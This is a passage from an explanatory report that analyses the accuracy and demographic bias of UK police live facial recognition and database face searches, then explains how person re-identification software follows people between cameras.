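Cambridgeshire Police's result in Peterborough fell between these two. They scanned 56,534 faces from vans and got ten alerts, nine of which they confirmed as correct. It is unclear whether the matching ran in the vans. The force defended the operations (Elworthy, 2026, *Police scan 56,000 faces using facial recognition in Peterborough*). *Facial Recognition Cameras Return to Peterborough City Centre* (Dublin, 2026) reports that the first operation produced seven correct identifications and two arrests, both for failing to appear in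 court. If the tenth alert was false, one alert in ten was wrong, about 20 times the Metropolitan Police's share. But one error is too few to establish a rate, and would be compatible with a long-run rate of anywhere from about one false alert per 10,000 faces scanned to one per two million.

These shares differ so much partly because wanted people are more common in some crowds than in others. Suppose a fraction p of passers-by are on the watchlist, the software recognises a fraction D of them, and it falsely flags a fraction F of everyone else. The share of alerts that are false is then:

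F(1 − p) ÷ [F(1 − p) + Dp]

The table applies this to a million passers-by, assuming that the software recognises 80 per cent of the people on the list. At the Metropolitan Police's rate, a million faces produce about three false alerts, compared with 100 at a rate of one in 10,000.

| Listed people per million passers-by | Correct alerts | Share of alerts false at the Metropolitan Police's rate | Share of alerts false at one in 10,000 |
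|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 800 | 0.4% | 11% |
| 100 | 80 | 4% | 56% |
| 10 | 8 | 28% | 93% |

Every row has the same number of false alerts but a different number of correct ones. The fewer correct alerts there are, the more likely it is that an officer acting on an alert has the wrong person.

The Metropolitan Police, who choose areas with a lot of crime, got about one correct alert for every 1,500 faces. In Peterborough the rate was one for every 6,300. If people on a watchlist had been as common at the railway stations as on the London streets, and as easy to recognise, half a million faces would have produced about 330 correct alerts. The railway police got none, a gap far too large to be bad luck.

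Part of the reason may be their watchlist, which covers only serious offences such as robbery, knife crime and sexual assault. The threshold may explain the rest. Jaffer (2026), in *'Orwellian mass surveillance'*, quotes the force as saying it set a "deliberately high threshold" to avoid misidentifying people. Nobody can say how much each contributed, because nobody knows how many listed people walked past. Officers at the deployments arrested 13 people without the software's help. They also arrested people wanted by other forces, so some wanted people were at the stations, although they may not have been on the list.

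*London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial* (Liang, 2026) reports that the trial cost about £320,000. The force has extended it to London Underground stations and will run it until November 2026. More scanning will give a better estimate of the false alert rate, but to find out why there are no correct alerts, the force would need to send volunteers whose photographs are on the watchlist past the cameras, as the National Physical Laboratory did.

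### From police vans to permanent cameras

A van typically scans a shopping street for a few hours, but a council's cameras can run all day. If a town had 200 permanent cameras with live face recognition, and each scanned 5,000 faces a day, the network would scan a million faces daily. At the Metropolitan Police's rate, it would produce about three false alerts a day, or nearly 1,200 a year. At a false-alert rate of one in 10,000 faces, it would produce 100 a day, or 36,500 a year.

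The false alert rate can be higher than one in 10,000. For NEC's software at its default threshold of 0.60 and a watchlist of 10,000, Mansfield estimated one false alert per 6,000 people, which would mean about 170 a day in the same town. The Metropolitan Police's rate is around 50 times lower, probably in large part because of a stricter threshold, so a town that buys the same software won't necessarily get the same results.

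Official guidance would allow a much higher false alert rate. The National Physical Laboratory cites a College of Policing recommendation that the rate should be below one in 1,000 in most situations. The imaginary town could have nearly 1,000 false alerts a day and still comply. The Metropolitan Police could have had more than 3,000 in the year to September 2025, which is more than the total number of alerts, true and false, that they actually had.

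The Home Office set the same limit, 0.1 per cent, for a trial at the port of Holyhead in November 2025, according to Biometric Update's *No false alerts in UK PoC of live facial recognition*. The system used one or two cameras at a time, and it is unclear where the matching ran. It scanned about 7,500 faces without a false alert, but a system that falsely flags one person in 2,500 would still have about a 5 per cent chance of achieving the same result.

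Permanent cameras also change who suffers from the errors, because the same people pass them every day. The laboratory's tests suggest that some people are more likely than others to trigger false alerts. With Corsight's software at threshold 55, all seven false alerts came from three of the 401 volunteers. In the tests of NEC's software on still photographs, one volunteer scored above 0.60 against five different strangers, and the laboratory could not find out why. A van in a shopping street might flag such a person once, but a camera at the entrance to her block of flats could flag her every time she goes out, for as long as the person she resembles stays on the watchlist.

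The operator could remove the watchlist entry or require a higher score for a match, but either change would make the wanted person harder to find. The operator could instead set the software to ignore the woman it wrongly matched, but it would have to store her face template to do so. A person who has done nothing would then be in the database because of the system's mistake.

### What police figures leave out

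The system records nothing when a listed person walks past without an alert, so police figures don't include a rate of missed matches. Only controlled tests can measure it. In the laboratory's tests, the software recognised between 79 and 94 per cent of listed people, but the conditions favoured it. The volunteers' watchlist photographs were sharp, well lit and taken on the same day as the video. Organisers had asked the volunteers not to look down at their phones, and the weather was sunny. In real use, police may have only an old photograph of someone who has been wanted for years, and nobody asks that person to face the camera.

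Even in these conditions, NEC's software did worse in denser crowds. It recognised 91 per cent of listed volunteers when up to 70 people a minute were walking towards the camera, and 85 per cent when there were more. On the busiest day, it recognised 91 per cent of people taller than 170 centimetres but 77 per cent of shorter people, probably because others hid them from view.

Equipment failures can also reduce accuracy. Extreme heat disabled the cameras at the Cardiff deployment, and the hastily installed replacement filmed smaller faces at worse angles. Recognition dropped markedly until the laboratory adjusted the settings for its tests. Engineers were on hand that day, but a fixed camera with a similar fault could fail to recognize people for months, because a lack of alerts could also mean that nobody on the watchlist had passed.

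Some false alerts may also be missing from the figures. A force can count an alert as false only if somebody discovers the mistake, usually by speaking to the person. Greater Manchester's force is unusually careful about this, and its register lists alerts that officers confirmed separately from those they did not. In Manchester city centre on 12 December 2025, the system scanned 40,766 faces and gave 15 alerts. The force listed 13 as true and confirmed, two as true but unconfirmed, and none as false.

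ID Tech Wire's *Essex Police reports 57 arrests after live facial recognition evaluation* (2026) describes a similar gap. In 22 deployments, Corsight's software scanned more than 353,000 faces and produced 173 alerts, and the evaluators counted all of them as correct. Officers intervened after 143 of them. It is unclear where the matching ran or how anyone checked the other 30 alerts. Most of those 30 were probably correct, but one error among them would give Essex roughly the same false alert rate per face as London.

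The error rate in the controlled test implies more errors than Essex recorded. The Essex system also ran at threshold 55, and Essex Police list a watchlist of 2,305 for one deployment. If the other lists were of similar length, that rate would produce about eight false alerts in 353,000 faces. The test may have overestimated the rate, since its seven false alerts came from only three people. Some errors in Essex may also have gone unnoticed. Essex could settle the question by having independent reviewers examine the saved images from the 30 alerts that led to no intervention.

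### What the officer checks

Police forces emphasise that a person, not the software, decides whether to stop someone. In Hertfordshire Constabulary's procedure, a specially trained officer reviews each alert before an officer approaches the person and assesses the match again. For every match, the Corsight software that the National Physical Laboratory tested saves the face from the video, the watchlist picture, the identity attached to it and the similarity score. A reviewer can then compare the two faces by eye, but usually in a hurry because the person is walking away.

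Such a review should catch obvious mistakes, like a match between people of very different ages. It is less likely to catch a false match between people who look alike, and at a strict threshold most of the remaining false alerts probably involve lookalikes. The reviewer also has little reason to expect an error, because at the Metropolitan Police's rate, an officer would see about 200 correct alerts for each false one.

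The few published outcomes suggest that the human check stops some errors but not most. Of the ten people whom the Metropolitan Police's system wrongly flagged in the year to September 2025, officers left four alone, spoke to six for less than five minutes each, and arrested none. The force does not explain whether a reviewer rejected the four alerts that led to no conversation or officers failed to reach the people in time. Eight of the ten were black, according to the BBC's *'No arrests from false facial recognition alerts'*. For the calendar year 2025, the Metropolitan Police's *Met wins judicial review over use of live facial recognition* reports 12 false alerts, none leading to an arrest. In Western Australia, officers approached and questioned the person after all nine false alerts. Police Commissioner Col Blanch said that nobody had complained.

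A false alert can also harm the person on the watchlist. The National Physical Laboratory points out that it may log that person as present at a place he never visited. The record may stand unless officers stop the passer-by and discover the mistake.

In the best-known British case, the Metropolitan Police's system matched Shaun Thompson to a picture of his brother in February 2024, and officers stopped him. Thompson described the experience to the BBC as "intimidating" and "aggressive".

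A stricter threshold helps less with close relatives than with strangers. In Mansfield's searches of still photographs, a pair of identical twins scored between 0.7 and 0.8 when compared with each other, as high as two pictures of the same person typically do. A pair of fraternal twins scored no higher than strangers. One pair of each is very little evidence, and the study had no figures for brothers who were not twins. A resemblance strong enough to mislead the software may well mislead an officer comparing the same two pictures. The officer then needs other information, such as a name or an identity document, and usually has to stop the person to get it. Thompson and the campaign group Big Brother Watch challenged the force's policy in court and lost in April 2026.

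## Why errors differ between demographic groups

Face recognition software is especially likely to confuse brothers and twins, but it also confuses some strangers more easily than others. In British tests, those strangers have mostly been black or Asian. The size of the difference between groups depends on the software and the threshold, and the tests are too small to measure it at strict settings.

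### One threshold, two error rates

To compare groups, testers apply the same threshold to everybody and calculate two rates for each group g:

false positive identification rate = false alerts on people in g ÷ passes by people in g who are not on the watchlist

missed-match rate = listed people in g who pass without an alert ÷ all passes by listed people in g

A count of false alerts cannot replace these rates. If most of the crowd belongs to one group, that group will probably get most of the false alerts, even if its members are no more likely than anyone else to trigger one.

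Small differences in similarity scores can produce large differences in error rates. Suppose the software gives pictures of two different people an average score of 0.10 in group A and 0.15 in group B. Two pictures of the same person average 0.75 in group A and 0.80 in group B. In each case, the scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.10. The watchlist has 1,000 people from each group, and the software never confuses someone in one group with someone in the other.

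| Threshold | False alerts, group A | False alerts, group B | Missed, group A | Missed, group B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 1 in 290 | 1 in 32 | 2.3% | 0.6% |
| 0.60 | 1 in 3,500 | 1 in 290 | 6.7% | 2.3% |
| 0.65 | 1 in 53,000 | 1 in 3,500 | 16% | 6.7% |

At a threshold of 0.60, people in group B are 12 times as likely as people in group A to be wrongly flagged. They are also more likely to be recognised correctly if they are on the list. Raising the threshold to 0.65 reduces false alerts for both groups, but the ratio between them grows from 12 to 15.

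In this example, a separate threshold of 0.65 for group B would give it the same error rates as group A has at 0.60. But the software would first have to classify every passer-by's ethnicity or sex, which would intrude further on privacy and introduce new errors. The practical alternative is a single threshold strict enough for the group with the most false alerts, but the software would then miss more listed people in every group.

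### Where the differences come from

The most common explanation for higher scores within a group is the training data. A network learns from its training pictures which facial differences matter. If few of them show people from a particular group, it gets little practice telling members of that group apart and may give them similar embeddings. More pictures don't guarantee equal results. Wilding and Booth's *Essex police pauses facial recognition camera use after study finds racial bias* mentions overtraining on black faces as a possible reason why one system recognised black people more often than others.

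Cameras can add to the problem. A camera that sets its exposure for a bright street may underexpose darker skin, losing detail that the network needs. Jennings's *Equality impact assessment* (2026), written for Essex Police, lists skin pigmentation, shadows and make-up among the factors that can affect performance. It also warns that matches become less reliable as children grow, especially when the stored picture is more than five years old.

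The quality of the watchlist pictures also matters. According to ecda's *Data Ethics Committee minutes* (2025), which record an independent panel's advice on public data projects in Essex, the police identified poor-quality uploaded images as the main reason for false positives. The supplier has since changed the system to reject such images. If poor-quality pictures are more common for one group, perhaps because the police have only street footage of its members, that group's errors will rise even if the network works equally well for all groups.

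Poor pictures cannot fully explain the differences between groups. In the British tests described below, large differences remained even though the testers photographed all the volunteers in the same way and retook unsatisfactory pictures.

### Tests of live systems

In the best-known test, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) compared 189 algorithms in 2019. South East Londoner's *Live facial recognition* summarises the result as a 10 to 100 times higher chance of misidentifying black and Asian faces than white ones, with black women having the most false matches. Such a wide range is a reason to test each product separately. Jennings reports that NIST's July 2022 results for Corsight, the supplier to Essex Police, showed one of the smallest gaps of any algorithm tested, although Corsight itself provided the results during procurement.

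The National Physical Laboratory tested British police systems on street footage. With NEC's software at a loose threshold of 0.56 and a watchlist of 178,000, 33 volunteers set off false alerts. Mansfield reports that 22 were black, eight Asian and three white, although black volunteers made only 29 per cent of the walks past the cameras. At the default threshold of 0.60, six or seven people set off false alerts, depending on the face detection settings, and none of them was white.

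Mansfield also estimated false alert rates for a watchlist of 10,000 with the same demographic mix as the Metropolitan Police's arrests. At a threshold of 0.60, black men, black women and Asian men would each set off a false alert about once in 4,300 to 4,700 passes, and the other groups less than once in 10,000. At 0.56, the rate would be one in 920 for black women and one in 5,800 for white men. With a watchlist of 1,000 based on arrests in South Wales, every group's rate would be below one in 30,000, even at the looser threshold.

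The difference between groups was less clear for missed matches. At a match threshold of 0.60, the software recognised 83 per cent of black women on the watchlist and 90 per cent of everyone else on it, a difference just short of the usual standard for statistical significance.

The laboratory calls a system equitable if the differences between groups are either not statistically significant or too small to matter in practice. Accepting differences that are too small to matter is reasonable for a van that visits a street occasionally. The significance condition is weak when errors are rare, because a large difference can easily fail to reach significance if the test has only six or seven affected people.

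National Physical Laboratory researchers found a similar pattern when they tested Corsight's software on the same footage. The table shows the share of passes that set off a false alert with a watchlist of 180,000.

| Group | Threshold 45 | Threshold 50 | Threshold 55 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black women | 5.02% | 2.67% | 0.83% |
| Black men | 1.76% | 0.59% | 0.20% |
| Asian women | 0.75% | 0% | 0% |
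| Asian men | 0.67% | 0.44% | 0.22% |
| White women | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| White men | 0.23% | 0% | 0% |

The differences were statistically significant at thresholds of 50 and below, but not at 55, which Essex Police use. The published averages imply that a single black woman triggered five of the seven false alerts at 55, on about half of her walks past the cameras. With another volunteer in her place, there could have been no false alerts for black women. So the test can't establish whether the system treats groups equally at 55.

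At a match threshold of 55, Corsight's software recognised 94 per cent of the black men on the watchlist and 86 per cent of the white men, but the difference was not statistically significant.

### The Essex study and the force's response

Essex Police also commissioned researchers at the University of Cambridge, who sent 188 actors past cameras on police vans in Chelmsford. Some of the matching may have run outside the vans, because Biometric Update's *Essex Police resume Corsight AI LFR with 57 arrests, no false matches* describes the system as running on software and cloud products from another company, Digital Barriers.

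The system recognised men more often than women, and black people significantly more often than people from other ethnic groups. Matt Bland, one of the researchers, told Wilding and Booth that an offender passing the cameras was more likely to be identified if he was black. False alerts were very rare, but four of the six people misidentified were black, compared with a quarter of the actors. If every actor had been equally likely to be misidentified, four or more of the six would have been black about 4 per cent of the time.

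The two studies differ on overall recognition rates as well as on ethnicity. Biometric Update's *Evaluations of Corsight live facial recognition follow Essex Police pause* reports that the system in the Cambridge study recognised only 50.7 per cent of people on the watchlist at threshold 55, compared with 89 per cent in the laboratory's test. The laboratory's same-day watchlist photographs and sunny weather may explain part of the gap. The Essex ethics panel advised the force to bring the two teams together to explain it.

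The force paused its deployments after receiving the Cambridge results. The last deployment before the pause was on 26 August 2025. The public learned of the pause only in March 2026, from an audit by the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), Britain's data protection regulator. The force asked its supplier to improve the software, took scientific advice and decided to keep the threshold at 55.

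Essex Police's *Live Facial Recognition* (2026) includes advice from Paul Taylor, the national police chief scientific adviser, against setting the threshold below 50 without an exceptional need, or above 55 because the system would miss more offenders. Lowering the threshold to 51 would raise the recognition rate by 1.7 percentage points and the false alert rate by 0.23 points. The second figure appears to be based on the laboratory's watchlist of 180,000. With a watchlist of 2,305, which Essex recorded for one deployment, the increase would be about 0.003 points, or one extra false alert for every 34,000 people scanned.

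When a force lowers its threshold, it recognises listed people more equally across demographic groups, but the false alerts fall less equally on innocent people. In the laboratory's test, lowering the threshold from 55 to 45 narrowed the gap in recognition between black and white men from eight points to five, while the false alert rate for black women rose sixfold.

Essex Police told the public that neither study had found that the algorithm "disproportionately or excessively falsely identifies individuals". This summary is too favourable, because the laboratory found clear disproportion at looser thresholds and too few errors to judge at a threshold of 55. The Cambridge result is consistent with this. The force's operational record can't settle the question either, because Jennings counts only four false alerts in about 2.6 million faces. That is an excellent overall rate, but far too few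 errors to compare groups.

In the laboratory's tests, NEC's software, Corsight's software and the database search software described below all produced more false matches for black volunteers than for white ones. But the tests used the same 401 people, so a few volunteers with easily confused faces could have influenced all three results. The Cambridge study is useful because it used different people.

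### Eight of ten false alerts

The Metropolitan Police's face recognition wrongly flagged ten people in the year to September 2025, and eight of them were black. The BBC quotes the force as saying that this figure was "based on a very small sample size" and that any imbalances were "not statistically significant".

Whether that is right depends on the comparison. If everyone scanned was equally likely to set off a false alert, the chance that eight or more of the ten would be black depends on how many of the people scanned were black:

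| Share of people scanned who were black | Chance of eight or more out of ten |
|---|---|
| 20% | 0.008% |
| 30% | 0.2% |
| 40% | 1.2% |
| 50% | 5.5% |
| 60% | 17% |

Forty per cent is a generous assumption. London Assembly's *New report by Zoë Garbett AM urges immediate pause* (2026) gives the black share of the population in three areas where the force deployed its cameras in 2024, and the highest was 40 per cent, in Thornton Heath. Shopping streets attract people from elsewhere, so the crowd may have a different ethnic mix from the residents. But the result would remain significant at the usual 5 per cent level unless about half or more of the people scanned were black.

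It is unclear which comparison the force made. It could have reached its conclusion correctly if it compared the false alerts with all its alerts, and about half of all alerts involved black people. But the correct alerts were for people on the watchlist, whose ethnicity depends on whom the police were looking for, so this comparison is a poor measure of the risk to everyone else in the crowd.

A small sample is a good reason for caution, but it can still be evidence of an imbalance. Eight out of ten is compatible with a long-run share between 44 and 97 per cent, so the force cannot tell from this whether the problem is slight or severe. But the result is hard to reconcile with a share of 40 per cent or less.

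The calculation assumes that the ten alerts were independent, and they may not have been. One watchlist picture can resemble several passers-by, and the software mostly confuses people of the same demographic group. If the ten alerts were five pairs, each caused by a single picture, the result would be more like four out of five. With 40 per cent of the crowd black, a result at least that high would happen by chance about 9 per cent of the time.

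The watchlist's demographic mix could also explain part of the imbalance. Suppose that 40 per cent of the crowd and 60 per cent of the watchlist are black, and that the software confuses people only with others in their own group, equally easily in both groups. Each black passer-by then has more listed people to be confused with than each other passer-by does, and half of the false alerts will involve black people. In a set of ten false alerts, eight or more would involve black people about 5 per cent of the time, even though the software distinguishes people equally well in both groups.

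The Metropolitan Police also rely on independent testing, which they say shows consistent performance across groups. But the laboratory's test may no longer apply to the system they use. POST gives the threshold behind these alerts as 0.6, the default. At that threshold, Mansfield estimated a false-alert rate about 50 times the rate the force recorded. If POST's figure is right, a stricter threshold cannot explain the difference. It might instead come from newer software, a different mix of people and pictures, or false alerts that nobody noticed.

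To settle the matter, the force could estimate the ethnic mix of the crowd at a sample of deployments and publish it with the location of each false alert. It could also repeat the laboratory's test with the current software and far more volunteers. Adding volunteers would help more than having the same people walk past the cameras more times.

### Watchlists and camera placement

A system that never made a mistake could still affect groups very unequally. Suppose 500 wanted people live in each of two neighbourhoods, and the police send their camera van to one three times as often as to the other. They will find roughly three times as many wanted people there, whatever algorithm or threshold they use.

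London's deployments are unevenly spread. More than half of those in 2024 were in areas with a higher black population than the city's average, according to research by Zoë Garbett, a Green member of the London Assembly. South East Londoner puts the 2025 figure at almost half. Neither figure is strong evidence alone, because it is unclear what share of London's areas are above the average. The high percentages in places such as Thornton Heath are more informative.

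The Metropolitan Police attribute the imbalance in alerts to their focus on crime hotspots, which often overlap with deprived areas. This argument has some merit, since people in those areas are also more likely to be victims of crime. But South East Londoner found that arrests from live face recognition were not distributed across London in the same way as offences. Jake Hurfurt of Big Brother Watch argues that the watchlists focus disproportionately on ethnic minorities.

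Watchlists draw heavily on photographs police take after arrests, so they reflect any inequality in who gets arrested. In the national arrest figures for 2020 to 2022 that the laboratory used, black people made up 9.6 per cent of arrests among the three largest ethnic groups, more than twice their share of the population. In 2022/23, police stopped and searched black people 4.5 times as often as white people. If face recognition leads to more arrests in the same areas, it will add more photographs of their residents to watchlists.

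The make-up of the watchlist can affect the number of alerts for each group more than differences in the software's accuracy do. In the laboratory's Corsight test, the software correctly identified 94 per cent of black men and 86 per cent of white men. If equal numbers of each were on the list and walked past, that gap would produce about 9 per cent more correct alerts for black men than for white men. Listing twice as many people from one group would produce twice as many alerts for that group.

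Essex Police say their past deployments show no disparity after an alert, intervention or arrest. But the force does not routinely record the demographic make-up of its watchlists, and a check that begins with the alert cannot show which groups were more likely to be on the list. The ICO has recommended that all forces routinely test for discriminatory outcomes, including those caused by watchlist composition.

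### Searching the police database

In retrospective searches, false matches harm people whose photographs are already in the database, because they may become suspects in a crime they had nothing to do with. The person in the submitted picture, usually a suspect, loses nothing if the software suggests somebody else.

The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) tested the Cognitec software used to search the Police National Database. The researchers submitted 3,513 pictures of volunteers who also had a photograph in a test database of about 180,000. With no minimum similarity score set, the software ranked the right person first in all but three searches. The researchers then ran 3,914 searches for volunteers who were not in the database, so every suggested match was wrong.

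| Group | Wrong match suggested, threshold 0.80 | Wrong match suggested, threshold 0.70 | Right match missed, threshold 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black women | 9.9% | 71.6% | 9.9% |
| Black men | 0.4% | 26.8% | 17.0% |
| Asian women | 3.0% | 48.0% | 3.1% |
| Asian men | 5.3% | 38.6% | 1.0% |
| White women | 0.1% | 14.9% | 7.9% |
| White men | 0.0% | 8.4% | 9.5% |

At a match threshold of 0.80, the software suggested a wrong match for black women about 100 times as often as for white women. It also wrongly matched young people more often, at a rate of 5.2 per cent for those aged 21 to 29 compared with 0.1 per cent for those aged 42 and over. At 0.90 there were no wrong matches, but the software missed 17 per cent of black men. Corsight's software had recognised black men better than any other group, so a group can be at a disadvantage with one product but not with another.

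The Home Office's *Summary* (2025), published with the test in December that year, said the problem arose "in a limited set of circumstances" and that the software finds the right person in over 99 per cent of searches at the setting police use. In the laboratory's results, the software reaches that rate only at thresholds of about 0.80 or below, where the differences between groups are large. The real database also holds about 19 million pictures, roughly 100 times as many as the test database, which creates many more chances of a false match.

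Police chiefs had known about the bias since September 2024. Wilding and Boffey report in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that the National Police Chiefs' Council raised the threshold enough to reduce the bias substantially. The share of searches that produced a possible match fell from 56 to 14 per cent. Forces complained that they were getting fewer leads, and the council reversed the change the following month. The council and the Home Office refused to say which threshold police now use.

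The fall from 56 to 14 per cent doesn't measure how many useful leads the forces lost. Some of the lost matches were certainly right, since blurred CCTV pictures tend to get low scores. Others were wrong, and the laboratory's results suggest that a disproportionate share of those were of black and Asian people and women. The council could have checked a sample of the lost matches against the outcomes of the investigations before it reversed its decision.

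The mix of people the police search for also affects each group's share of the errors. The laboratory recalculated its results at a threshold of 0.70, as if the searches had the same mix as national arrests. Black women then made up 1 per cent of searches but 9 per cent of the people wrongly placed first in the results. For Asian men the figures were 7 and 27 per cent, and for white men 69 and 29 per cent. The test database contained equal numbers from each group, unlike the real one, so the actual percentages will differ. The laboratory concluded that the mix of searches can have a larger effect than algorithmic bias, but the bias is also clearly large at this threshold.

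The Home Office relies on human checks to prevent harm. A trained operator compares the suggested faces, and an investigating officer then looks for other evidence. By November 2025, forces had reported no wrongful arrests from these database searches. Wilding and Booth have since reported that police arrested a man for burglary after retrospective software confused him with another man of South Asian heritage. The burglary took place in a city 100 miles away that he had never visited. They do not say which database the police searched.

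The Association of Police and Crime Commissioners (APCC) said that the lack of evidence of harm in individual cases was "more by luck than design". The ICO's *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025) called it "disappointing" that nobody had told the regulator about the bias until late November 2025, more than a year after police chiefs learned of it.

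### An algorithm "without bias"

The Home Office plans to replace the database software. In its November announcement, *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026), it describes a new retrospective algorithm as independently tested and "proven to be highly accurate and without bias". Forces will be able to adopt it from 2027. The announcement does not name the algorithm or the test report.

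It probably refers to an algorithm by Idemia, which the Home Office chose for a new national face-matching service. If so, a second Home Office *Summary* (2025) had earlier described the algorithm more carefully. It reported that at some settings the algorithm is accurate and has "no significant demographic variation in performance", and the Home Office promised to monitor it in use. This finding applies only to those settings, so a police force that later lowers the threshold to get more leads, as happened with the old software, could bring the differences back.

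The National Physical Laboratory (2025) tested Idemia's algorithm with the same collection of volunteers' pictures as before, which includes 60 black women. Even if none of them produced a false match, up to about 5 per cent of black women could still have faces the software easily confuses with others'. Testing several hundred women would give a much stronger result than testing more photographs of the same 60.

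To verify the claim, the Home Office would need to identify the exact software version and publish both error rates for each group at the threshold forces will use. The test should include blurred CCTV pictures and old custody photographs, because the existing test pictures are mostly good and recent. It should also use a database closer to the real one in size and composition. After the launch, forces would need to publish any change of threshold and how often operators reject suggested matches for each group.

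### Smaller networks and matching by body

Test results apply only to the software and version tested. Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software* notes that the police database uses version 5.5 of Cognitec's software, not the current 5.9, and that the company says its updates have greatly reduced bias. Essex Police once planned to set their threshold using the 0.6 figure from the test of NEC's software, but they use Corsight's software, which has an unrelated scale.

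The same caution applies when engineers shrink a network to fit inside a camera, because the National Physical Laboratory tested the full software on ordinary computers. A compressed network produces slightly different embeddings, and therefore different scores, so a threshold that worked for the original may no longer be right. A small drop in average accuracy can hide a large drop for one group. If compression reduces accuracy by half a percentage point overall, and the whole loss falls on a group that makes up 5 per cent of the test pictures, accuracy for that group drops by ten percentage points. A supplier can check for this by testing both versions on the same people and reporting each group's errors separately.

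A less powerful chip may have to skip poor images to keep up with live video. It would then miss more people the camera films badly, such as short people in a crowd, who are more often women and teenagers.

Systems that follow people by body and clothing need separate tests. They first have to detect a person, and a detector that often overlooks wheelchair users or small children would leave those people out of every later search. Matching can also go wrong when people dress alike, such as pupils in the same school uniform or women in similar black robes. The software has less to distinguish them by, so it could attach one person's movements to another.

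Standard scores for person re-identification average over everyone in the test, so they do not reveal differences in error rates between demographic groups. *CityGuard* (Fu, Meng and colleagues, 2026) presents a system for "bias-resilient" identity search across city cameras. The reported improvements are in handling changes of viewpoint, partly hidden bodies and unfamiliar surroundings. Solving these problems would not guarantee equal error rates for different groups.

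## Following people between cameras without their faces

Person re-identification (re-ID) can trace the woman in the green coat through the town without her face or name. A single face match or card payment can then link her name to the whole route.

### From a figure to a route

As in face recognition, the software starts with a detector, which here draws a box around each person in a frame. The cropped images can be very small. Those in Market-1501, a widely used test collection, are 128 pixels tall and 64 wide. The head takes up perhaps 18 pixels of that height, too few for reliable face recognition.

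A neural network then turns the whole figure into an embedding. Fauzan, Doan and colleagues (2026), in *Separating Protocol Effects from Spatio-Temporal Evidence in Person Re-Identification Re-Ranking*, trained a standard network that produces 2,048 numbers per figure. Such networks commonly learn from three pictures at a time: one of a person (a), another of the same person (p) and one of somebody else (n). Training reduces a quantity called the loss:

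L = max(0, d(a, p) − d(a, n) + m)

Here d is the distance between two embeddings and m is a margin, 0.3 in this case. The loss is zero when the stranger's picture is at least m further from a than the matching picture is. Engineers often pick strangers who look like the person in a, so that the network has to learn finer differences than the colour of a coat. Some networks also divide the figure into horizontal strips, six in one design that Asperti and colleagues describe, so that they assess shoes separately from hair.

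To search, the software compares the query with every stored figure, usually with the same cosine formula as for faces, and ranks the figures by similarity. Within one camera, a tracker has already joined successive pictures of each person into a track. To link tracks from different cameras, the software can also use time and place:

score = s + γ log [P(x | same person) ÷ P(x)]

Here s is the visual similarity, x is the pair of cameras and the time between the two pictures, and γ sets how much the timing counts. The fraction compares how common x is among pairs of pictures of the same person with how common it is among all pairs. If the walk from the station to the high street takes two minutes, a green coat that appears on the high street after two minutes gets a higher score than one that appears after two hours.

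Fauzan and colleagues tested this formula on Market-1501. Two pictures taken up to 800 frames apart, or about half a minute of ordinary video, were 20 to 30 times more likely than a random pair to show the same person. Using time and place raised the share of searches that ranked the right person first from 94.3 to 98.4 per cent. Half of that gain came from a quirk of the test. It never counts a picture from the camera that took the search picture as a correct answer, so the software can improve its score by ranking everything from that camera lower. The other half came from timing, since it disappeared when the researchers shuffled the time stamps.

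Timing can also mislead, because it indicates how plausible a match is, not whether it shows the same person. In one search, adding timing pushed the right person into second place, behind a stranger who had passed another camera 600 frames after the query.

Small error rates add up over a route. The woman in the green coat passes 12 cameras, so the software has to make 11 links. If each link is right 98.4 per cent of the time and the errors are independent, it gets the whole route right about 84 per cent of the time. At 94.3 per cent per link, the figure falls to 52 per cent.

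### Benchmark scores and street conditions

Researchers usually report two measures. Rank-1 is the share of searches in which the top result shows the right person. Mean average precision (mAP) also depends on where the person's other pictures appear in the list. Suppose the gallery contains three pictures of the woman, and the software ranks them first, third and sixth. The share of correct results up to each of these positions is 1/1, 2/3 and 3/6. The average of the three is 72 per cent, and mAP is the mean of this figure over all searches. The search is a complete success under Rank-1, but an operator who wants her whole route also needs the other two pictures.

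The table shows results for a system from *Thinking Before Matching* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2026). An ordinary re-ID network picks the five images most similar to the query, and a model that handles both images and text then compares each one with the query.

| Test collection | Conditions | Rank-1 | mAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Market-1501 | Six cameras outside a supermarket, in daylight | 96.5% | 92.5% |
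| CUHK03 | Two cameras on a university campus | 87.7% | 85.6% |
| MSMT17 | Morning, noon and afternoon | 86.8% | 69.3% |
| PRCC | People who changed their clothes | 46.4% | 46.2% |

The last row shows the difference between short-term and long-term re-ID. *Emergent AI Surveillance* (Nguyen, Stoykova and Arazo, 2025) explains that short-term re-ID assumes people look much the same from one camera to the next, as they do during a single airport visit. Long-term re-ID has to recognise them after they have changed clothes or put down a bag. Clothing covers most of the figure, so a network that has learned to rely on it will rank a stranger in a similar green coat above the same woman in a red one. The size of the drop varies. Zhang and colleagues' system reached 78.8 per cent mAP on VC-Clothes, another collection with changed clothes. Systems designed for changed clothes may also do better on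 PRCC.

A change of camera lowers accuracy too. Pictures from one camera share its lighting, angle and image quality, and the network partly encodes these instead of the person. Song, Park and Lee (2025), in *Exploring the Camera Bias of Person Re-Identification*, found that the network therefore rates different people on the same camera as too similar, especially in places missing from its training data.

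Re-ID accuracy can drop drastically in a new place. In *Following the Clues*, Aufschläger, Shoeb and colleagues (2025) trained a standard network on Market-1501. It scored 91.3 per cent mAP on that dataset and 11.8 per cent on the campus pictures of CUHK03. The CUHK03 pictures are harder in any case, but a network trained on them scored 65.6 per cent, so most of the loss came from the move to an unfamiliar place. A town that buys re-ID software because of its benchmark scores could get results closer to 11.8 per cent than to 91.3.

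Operators can recover some of the loss without labelling any pictures. Song and colleagues corrected each embedding f using the average embedding (m) and the spread (σ) of all the pictures from its camera c:

corrected f = (f − m_c) ÷ σ_c

Removing much of the camera's own effect on the images raised one network's mAP by about nine percentage points on Market-1501, a dataset it had not been trained on. Asperti and colleagues also report that networks trained on unlabelled footage are catching up with those trained on labelled pictures. An operator with months of recordings has plenty of unlabelled footage to train on, so a system that performs poorly in its first week may improve.

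The standard tests are also easier than searching a real camera network because the person in the query always appears in the gallery. On a real network, she may never have passed another camera, but the system will still rank someone first. The operator then needs a similarity threshold or has to check the pictures by eye.

### How a name attaches to a route

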